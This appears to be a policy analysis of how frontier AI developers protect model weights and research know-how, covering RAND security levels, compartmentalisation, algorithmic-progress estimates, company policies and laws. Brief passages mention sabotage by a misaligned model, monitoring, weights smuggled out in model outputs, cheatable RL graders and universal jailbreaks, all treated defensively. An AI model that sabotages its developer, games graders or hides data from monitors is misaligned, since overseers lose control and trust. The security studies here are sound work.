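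The workshop participants consistently ranked human sources as the greatest threat. The category covers bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates, as well as employees who say too much at a conference. RAND offers little public evidence of leaks through conversation. It gives no real case of elicitation, and its example of a dangerous former employee is evidently Linwei Ding, who copied files while he still worked at Google. But conversations leave no log, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

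Even the weakest attackers could carry out several of the attacks, including using stolen passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tampering with software packages. These attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. The experts also worried about companies' own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read every team's files may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team, and this risk grows as companies give AI agents more access.

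### One question at five security levels

The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups so that people see only what their own work requires. As an example, RAND imagines a company whose training team has a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read.

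| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains by breaking into her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the recipe in the training team's files | The recipe and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams would raise an alarm |
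| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, even with full control of her team's servers |
| ISL5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated buildings on a storage device | The same, with no network connection to the training team |

At ISL2, compartments are only a habit that managers encourage. At ISL3, each one has a codeword, its own confidentiality agreement and a list of authorised people, which software enforces. At ISL4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, and the operating system tracks Chen's summary into any document she writes from it. The company also sets canary traps by giving people slightly different versions of a secret, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe.

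Every level also assumes suitable protection for the weights themselves.

Compartments work best when a secret has many parts. A thief who wants to reproduce the company's whole pipeline would have to recruit someone in each compartment. But a single member of the training team could give away the recipe, and a technique that takes one sentence to explain can't be divided. For such a secret, compartments mainly reduce the number of people who could leak it, deliberately or by accident.

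#### What secrecy costs researchers

RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden on researchers. The burden would be noticeable at ISL3, which bans personal devices for AI research, restricts USB drives and subjects staff to spot checks. ISL4 would also affect researchers' private lives. They would need approval for foreign travel, would have to report relationships that might expose them to coercion, and could work remotely only from approved locations. They would also lose AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers, a considerable handicap now that AI writes so much code.

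ISL5 bans remote work on insights and may require staff to live at or near the site. Only people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, could see certain insights. A company that recruits worldwide would have to exclude some of its best researchers from its most important work. Secure buildings and vetting can take years to arrange, so RAND advises any company that may need them to start planning now.

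The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the need for compartmentalisation and protection against insiders. They disagreed about physical security. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against a state. Each group was probably generalising from the attackers it knew best.

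Measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture were also highly controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would have serious downsides. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify those downsides. RAND's study can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't estimate the value of particular insights or how much research a company would lose.

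### One model or the ability to build many

RAND contrasts the immediate use of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of a stolen insight. A thief with the weights and enough hardware can run the model at once, but has only that model. A better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Someone who stole RLHF before its inventors published it, for example, would have had no new model to run but could have made each later model more useful.

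This resembles the difference between Sinovel's turbine software and Micron's manufacturing methods. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use a training method might sell it to someone who has them. The gain then depends on how much the buyer spends on training:

saving = cost of the training run × (1 − 1 ÷ efficiency gain)

A threefold gain in efficiency lets a developer get the same result with a third of the computing power. A company planning a $1 billion run would save about $667 million, while one planning a $10 million run would save about $6.7 million. The smaller company's saving wouldn't cover a state-level OC4 operation, which RAND budgets at up to $10 million. The larger company could pay for the theft, spend another $50 million adapting the method to its own systems, and still save more than $600 million on its first run.

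Either company could also keep its budget the same and train a better model. The larger company would get a model that would otherwise have cost $3 billion.

Some post-training and inference insights are exceptions to the rule that large developers gain most. A small team can apply a new fine-tuning or prompting technique to a free open-weight model without paying for a large training run. RAND therefore suggests giving these insights particular attention if they could help with dangerous tasks.

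RAND uses DeepSeek as its example of algorithms making up for scarce chips. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests after a much cheaper final training run. The comparison is weaker than it looks because analysts whom RAND cites put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek is also evidence that good methods are valuable, but not that a rival could steal them and get the same results.

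### How fast algorithms improve

RAND's case for protecting insights rests partly on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 230 models and estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. That rate multiplies efficiency by about 2.8 a year, which RAND rounds to three. The total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

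Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind that figure. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. When they added other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested themselves, the total was still below 100-fold.

Their explanation is that a few innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run ten billion times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach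 a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

They then projected the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023:

352 (switching to the transformer) × 3.7 (balancing model size and data better) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

If they are right, the smaller company in the earlier example may save less than $6.7 million. Suppose a method triples efficiency in a $1 billion run but multiplies it by only 1.5 in a $10 million run. The smaller company would save $3.3 million, a third of its budget instead of two-thirds.

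Scale can also make theft more tempting. An innovation may show its value only in large experiments, so a company short of chips might never discover it. With a competitor's stolen results, the company would know which expensive experiment to run. It would still need a large cluster to benefit, so the company most likely to want such a secret is one with thousands of chips but fewer than the leaders.

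Stolen techniques may also be worth less in combination than their individual gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations whose individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining them achieved only 7.9-fold. This is also a problem for strict compartmentalization, because researchers who can't see one another's work may not realise that their improvements overlap.

#### A wide range of estimates

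Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the eight-month estimate, now has serious doubts about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts a criticism that the true rate could have been as much as nine times slower. Yet his current best guess is a tenfold gain every year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess is higher than the eight-month estimate partly because it includes post-training, which earlier estimates didn't fully capture.

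Ho also questions the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who extrapolated their results to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than any they had tested. He thinks better data explains much of the progress as well. If so, someone who stole a training method without the data might gain less than they expected.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates and gives the most weight to the computing power needed to run a model, which has fallen faster than hardware improvements alone explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a capability level another model has already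 reached.

The last column of the table shows how long the field would take, at each rate, to make the threefold gain in the example. That time is a rough measure of the head start a thief would get.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Time to gain threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 18 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 14 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 13 months |
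| Amodei | 4-fold | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3 months |

Know-how is therefore important in a fast-moving field, but any single secret is short-lived. MIRI's figure may be the most relevant to a thief who is behind, because it describes catching up. If it is roughly correct, such a thief could often get the same saving by waiting a few months instead of stealing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that continued progress of this kind could eventually let people train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

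None of these estimates measures the value of secrets, because they also count published ideas. The two most important innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, appeared in public papers in 2017 and 2022, so any developer could have used them without stealing anything. The analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much later progress depends on secrets.

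### How long a secret lasts

RAND thinks some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Competitors often don't need the details, because once they know that something works, they know where to look. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within months of OpenAI's first one, but OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its reasoning traces, so R1 may not have been an independent discovery.

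According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The lead can shrink quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests. Those tests covered more than hacking, so his estimate may still have been right.

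These gaps are only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts, because they also reflect large differences in chips and data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If companies with so much less computing power are only months behind, they must be getting good ideas from their own researchers, published papers, distillation or leaks.

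A technique is no longer secret once it is published, and developers of open-weight models often publish their methods as well as their weights. Techniques also spread when staff change employers, though this is harder to observe. RAND notes that former employees may not realise that something they know is a trade secret. Once they have taken a technique to other companies, a thief can steal it from whichever company has the weakest security, so the first company's precautions no longer protect it.

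A secret may last longer if it consists of hundreds of small lessons, including what failed. Some of RAND's experts stressed the value of knowing what doesn't work. Successful methods tend to appear in products and papers, but failed experiments usually stay in internal documents, and a competitor without those documents may spend money repeating them.

More capable models could make know-how more valuable to steal, but for a shorter time. When AI systems do the research, a technique that halves the computation needed to run them lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people, efficiency was a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI could perform. An inference technique that now saves a company money could therefore speed up all its research. But competitors' AI researchers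 would be looking for the same technique, and might find it before a thief had put the stolen version to use.

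## What company policies and laws protect first

Public rules on AI security mostly cover model weights. Some also include research know-how, training data and practice tasks, but usually for reasons other than preventing theft. Anthropic has published unusually detailed security plans, including which attackers it doesn't expect to stop.

### Anthropic's plans and its advice to others

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, names four capabilities that call for stronger protection. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks all leading developers should do.

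| Capability | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections, called ASL-3, or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least the same protections, applied to more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
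| Sabotage by a misaligned model with wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and on how it monitors them | Monitoring, code review and restrictions on what models can reach |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research and full records of its AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on even the most privileged staff |

ASL-3 measures include filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the weights. The first row describes Anthropic's most powerful models at the start of 2026. The policy also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, such as Model 2, if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

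SL4, the lowest security level meant to stop an ordinary state operation, appears only in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer and committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

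For security, that argument depends on who has the best model. Better security at Anthropic prevents little harm if a thief can take an equally good model from a competitor, but it prevents more if Anthropic is well ahead, because the thief couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere. The policy partly reflects this, since Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research, no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

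Hacking is not among the four capabilities, although it was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. The company improved its security anyway. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by early April the company considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

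Blocking outgoing traffic from a cluster protects everything on it, including code and research notes. A company trying to protect its weights can therefore make its other secrets safer too, at least from a thief who breaks in over the network.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard should stop. The standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but the revision excluded any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state.

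Anthropic justified the change by citing the harms it feared at the time. Widespread misuse for biological weapons would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees were able to steal the model. With automated AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

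The first argument understates the harm one insider could do by publishing the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model at once. Anthropic can't recall published weights, though it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it. The second argument no longer matches Anthropic's policy, which now recommends SL4 against theft of a model that can automate research.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is's account of the weight security appendix in the company's August 2026 risk report. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

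In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Even if it achieves this against most attackers by number, the exceptions include the states that could make the fullest use of a stolen model, because they have the chips to run many copies.

The August report lists ten security controls, several of them aimed at misuse of legitimate access. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the controls from the public version and didn't identify which six. Removing them is sensible because they would help an attacker, but outsiders can't judge how well any particular control works without them.

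In practice, Anthropic gives priority to protecting the weights of its most capable models. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows that Claude Sonnet 4 had only the weaker ASL-2 measures, while the more capable Opus 4.6 had ASL-3. The report's summary lists controls against weight theft for ASL-3 but not for ASL-2.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic design, in which a dangerous capability triggers stronger protection. The table compares their 2025 versions with Anthropic's 2026 policy.

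| Policy | What triggers stronger security | What it mainly protects | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research | Weights, and models against tampering | Sophisticated insiders and the most skilled state hackers, under the present ASL-3 standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Models and the systems around them | Doesn't use RAND's attacker classes |
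| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research | Weights | Depends on the recommended level |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it recommended a security level for each capability: SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 is meant to stop only a lone professional, so a criminal gang might still steal a model that could help with weapons or hacking.

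OpenAI's policy treats hacking ability as a trigger, while Anthropic's doesn't. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that a model able to automate AI research calls for SL4. That capability matters most to a rival developer or a state, whereas hacking ability would also attract criminals.

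### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest wording. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The Act mentions protecting algorithms and data only in this preamble, which creates no duty by itself.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security chapter is much more specific than the Act about weights, which it calls model parameters. A developer that signs the code must decide which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased parameters. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one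 anyone can already download, which fits the evidence that free alternatives reduce the value of a stolen model.

The code treats training data mainly as something an insider might tamper with. Developers should check the data for signs of tampering, but the code sets out no comparable measures to keep anyone from copying it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. Each must publish a framework that includes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company can choose modest protections as long as it describes them honestly and follows them. Anthropic keeps a separate document for SB 53, so the gaps in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't necessarily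 mean that it is failing to comply with the law.

| Rule | Duty to prevent theft | Deadline for reporting a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Choose which attackers to stop and protect unreleased weights accordingly | Five days, if it is a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a description of weight security and follow it | 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury |
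| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, from January 2027 | 72 hours, if it meets the law's definition of a critical incident |

Under California's reporting rule, unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for two years to speed up its own research, the developer would therefore have no duty to tell the state about the theft, even if it discovered it on the first day.

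The New York legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which made theft of weights a reportable incident if there was evidence that the theft had increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

Small models can also fall outside these laws. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate is:

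operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on as much data as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 (30 trillion tokens) would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1% of the threshold, so a small distilled model with a dangerous skill would probably not count. New York's original bill also covered some distilled models.

None of these AI laws requires a developer to protect its training methods or practice tasks. Trade secret law covers both, and prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding in a case about computing know-how. But it treats the secret as the owner's property and punishes the thief afterwards, whereas the AI laws put duties on the owner for the public's benefit. A company that guards its know-how carelessly doesn't break trade secret law, though it may lose the right to sue.

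### The reviews of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for securing model weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating and notes that it applies to the companies rather than to particular models.

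Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the reviews, and said that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious objection, because many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as software limits on copying, are invisible from outside. A reviewer who can't see them might score a company too low, or miss a weakness and score it too high.

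But the objection affects the exact rating more than the main finding. Anthropic's August report excludes the most skilled state hackers and sophisticated insiders, roughly as expected for a company near SL3. The reviews and the company disagree about how close it is to stopping every attacker at that level, but not about whether it could stop a determined state.

An earlier break-in is weaker evidence. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI with help from Claude. Their team was smaller than the ten-person gang that SL3 should stop, but getting into a company doesn't necessarily give access to its weights, which may be on a separate and better protected network.

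The reviews also revived the argument about the drawbacks of stricter security. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, though these measures could slow research. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. None of the laws described above would require them to reach SL4.

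Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies are already hiring from US intelligence agencies. People from these agencies know how states recruit insiders, which few software engineers do. But their knowledge is useful only if the company accepts the restrictions they recommend.

### Preparing for SL5

Anthropic has begun testing how extreme security would affect its work, mainly through two efforts that it calls "moonshot" projects in its roadmap. One explores running its key research and computing on networks with no outside connection, as SL5 would require for models not yet in production. The other checks that the answers leaving a data centre come from the intended model.

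In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that after initial discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of its isolation project from May to September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It plans to run inference for some models in isolated environments in the near future, but it has not published the measured loss.

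Anthropic concentrated on the computing environment and did little work on physical security. An isolated network protects much less if a thief can walk in and remove a storage device. In October, the company added physical security to its goals, partly because it is building its own data centres.

The checking project produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now digitally signs all its internal token traffic. So far this has caught one harmless error. Anthropic says the purpose is to ensure that nobody has altered the model's output, but a similar check could also detect weights hidden in answers.

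Outside the companies, the SL5 Task Force is working out what the highest security level would require in practice, so that developers could adopt it quickly if they needed to. Another approach is to classify everything a developer holds by sensitivity, as governments do with documents, and protect each class accordingly. Anthropic's published goals don't include such a scheme, though some of its security plans are secret.

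The dates in the roadmap are uncomfortably close together. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for the industry at that point. Its main goal for hardening its own systems is due on July 1, 2027, when it aims to have completed only "a strong majority" of the items on its list. Anthropic has not said that meeting this target would achieve SL4.

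### Why weights come first

Model weights are easy to write rules about because they can be treated as a file. An auditor can ask for a list of everywhere the file is stored, everyone who can open it and every time someone copied it. A lawmaker can define its theft as a single event with a date, and a company can describe how it guards the file without revealing secrets.

Rules about research know-how are much harder to write. An auditor couldn't count the copies of an insight as small as Xiaomi's change of optimizer. A company also couldn't list its most valuable insights in a public framework without telling competitors what to look for.

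#### Where the focus fits the harm

Protecting weights is meant to stop a thief from using a capable model without its safeguards, which is why both rows on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's table mention theft of weights.

Anthropic's recommendations match the risk less closely for models that can automate research. It recommends SL4 security for them because such a model could disrupt the balance of power between countries. A rival state that stole the model could automate its own research at once, but it might also catch up by stealing the methods used to produce the model. The recommendations for this capability mention theft of weights and unauthorised changes to models, but not theft of those methods.

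Some discoveries are dangerous by themselves. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threatened cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary who stole these discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive data. The thief would need a description of the method, not the model that found it, so rules that cover only weights would not apply. Companies have to guard such discoveries in much the same way as algorithmic insights, though RAND's use of that term excludes them because they don't improve AI systems.

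In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the ASL-2 standard's commitment to protect against distillation, because models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. Its August 2026 report treats distillation as a measurable risk. According to ai.rud.is, an attack counts as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copied model improves at coding, hacking or biology. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be about 15,000 times that, if an exchange is comparable to a transcript. Anthropic described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

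#### Data and know-how as things to watch

Anthropic closely checks its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks used to train its models, because faulty ones can teach a model bad behaviour. In April 2026, the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, such as broken tasks and graders that a model could cheat. These checks would not reveal theft, because copying an environment leaves it unchanged.

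One of the roadmap's goals could help against both problems. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for signs of sabotage or theft by insiders. Records like these might have exposed Ding's uploads months earlier. But they would also gather much of the company's know-how in one place instead of dividing it into compartments, so they would need very strong protection.

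Anthropic has begun to compartmentalize its risk reports slightly. Its policy used to give all regular staff the full text. Since July 2026, the company has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a version with minor redactions to other regular staff. It said some information in the reports was sensitive enough to need tighter limits as its workforce grew.

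## Weights first or research secrets first: the published arguments

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and most lawmakers prioritise protecting weights. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies should give their research secrets top-level protection years before their weights needed it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would protect the weights first. The two are considering different points in time, so much of their disagreement depends on how far AI has already sped up AI research.

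### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets

A thief who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have had a model that soon went out of date. But companies were already inventing methods, such as new kinds of reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, for building much more capable systems. A thief who learned those methods could use them in every later training run. Aschenbrenner also thought that developers were running out of text to train on, and that a country without the new methods would therefore get stuck however many chips it had.

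He expected the secrets to be worth as much to China as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he guessed that export controls roughly tripled Chinese companies' computing costs. He thought companies could keep such secrets because perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough. He cited quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though, he had been told, an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe it out.

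Aschenbrenner also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early the next year, a German physicist ruled graphite out because of a faulty measurement. Without Fermi's result to correct the error, the German project chose heavy water. Aschenbrenner considers this a decisive mistake, though the project had other problems too.

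Aschenbrenner also wanted companies to start preparing immediately to protect weights, since the work would take years. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because China could put it to work at once. But he put research secrets first because companies were already exposing them.

### How his premises have held up

He was right that the important methods were already being developed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later in 2024, and reinforcement learning now accounts for a growing share of what models can do.

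Aschenbrenner overestimated how far ahead the leaders would get. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open-weight models to fall behind. But DeepSeek had a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's, and the best open-weight models are still only months behind.

Aschenbrenner could reply that rivals kept up because the secrets leaked within 12 to 24 months, as he had predicted. The public record doesn't rule this out, but it contains no case of a central training method reaching a Chinese developer through espionage. Ding's documents were about computing infrastructure, and DeepSeek has published architectural advances of its own. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation has made Chinese companies' development much faster and cheaper. If they are right, guarding the methods would not have stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the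 answers American companies sell.

His complaint about weak security has held up better. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought SL5 might take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget. The recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic found a level of security similar to the one Ladish guessed. Different people made these estimates, so they don't establish a precise trend, but they suggest that security has improved little on RAND's scale in almost three years.

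### Greenblatt's order

Greenblatt wants a developer to have SL5 protection against theft of its weights by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, he wants it to protect its algorithmic secrets to the same level and prevent unauthorised internal use, in which an intruder runs the model on the developer's own computers. A foreign state could, for example, do weapons research this way without copying anything.

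He defines SL5 as security that gives an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. A commenter with a background in formal security replied that no known measures could achieve that and that companies would never accept the isolation RAND recommends. The commenter would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence on what companies will accept. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power devoted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so strict rules for one sensitive model didn't idle the company's chips. But these environments were far less restrictive than a fully isolated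 network, and the researchers had other models to work with.

Greenblatt says "ten times faster" could mean either that AI software progresses ten times faster, or that researchers' labour is ten times faster but a shortage of chips limits the results. He accepts that complete protection against states might be less urgent in the second case, but would still want SL5.

### How much faster research has become

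Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI progress rose sharply during 2026. In April, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports that, around the same time, Anthropic thought doubling the speed of overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing.

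The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index that combines scores from many tests.

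Other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current effect to AI. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

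Other measurements are less dramatic. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the discovery of software flaws has accelerated appreciably, but published improvements to algorithms have not. Companies keep many improvements private, so this may be weak evidence about their internal research. OpenAI reports that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

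Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate implies for researchers. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If better algorithms alone doubled the rate of progress, they would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important:

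speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × change in computing for experiments)

If computing stays the same, labour must be four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that Anthropic may already have reached the labour version of Greenblatt's threshold, with security near SL3. The software version is still far off.

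### What a stolen research model would be worth

A simple formula gives the value of such a model to a thief:

extra months of progress = (r − 1) × t

Here r is how many times faster the thief's research goes with the stolen model, and t is how many months the thief can use the model before getting an equally good one some other way.

| Situation | Calculation | Extra months |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives little help | (1.1 − 1) × 6 | 0.6 |
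| Low end of Cotra's range for algorithms | (2 − 1) × 6 | 6 |
| High end of Cotra's range | (3 − 1) × 6 | 12 |
| High end, with three quarters of the thief's experiment chips diverted to running the model | (1.5 − 1) × 6 | 3 |
| High end, but the thief loses its chips after two months | (3 − 1) × 2 | 4 |
| High end, but a free model already doubles the thief's speed | (3 − 2) × 6 | 6 |

The effect of the chip shortage in the fourth row follows from Cotra's formula. Labour that is nine times faster, with a quarter of the experiments, gives √(9 × ¼) = 1.5. The shortage is a serious obstacle for a thief because research agents use a lot of computing power. At customer prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of it a day, so supplying 1,000 researchers at that rate for six months would cost about $110 million.

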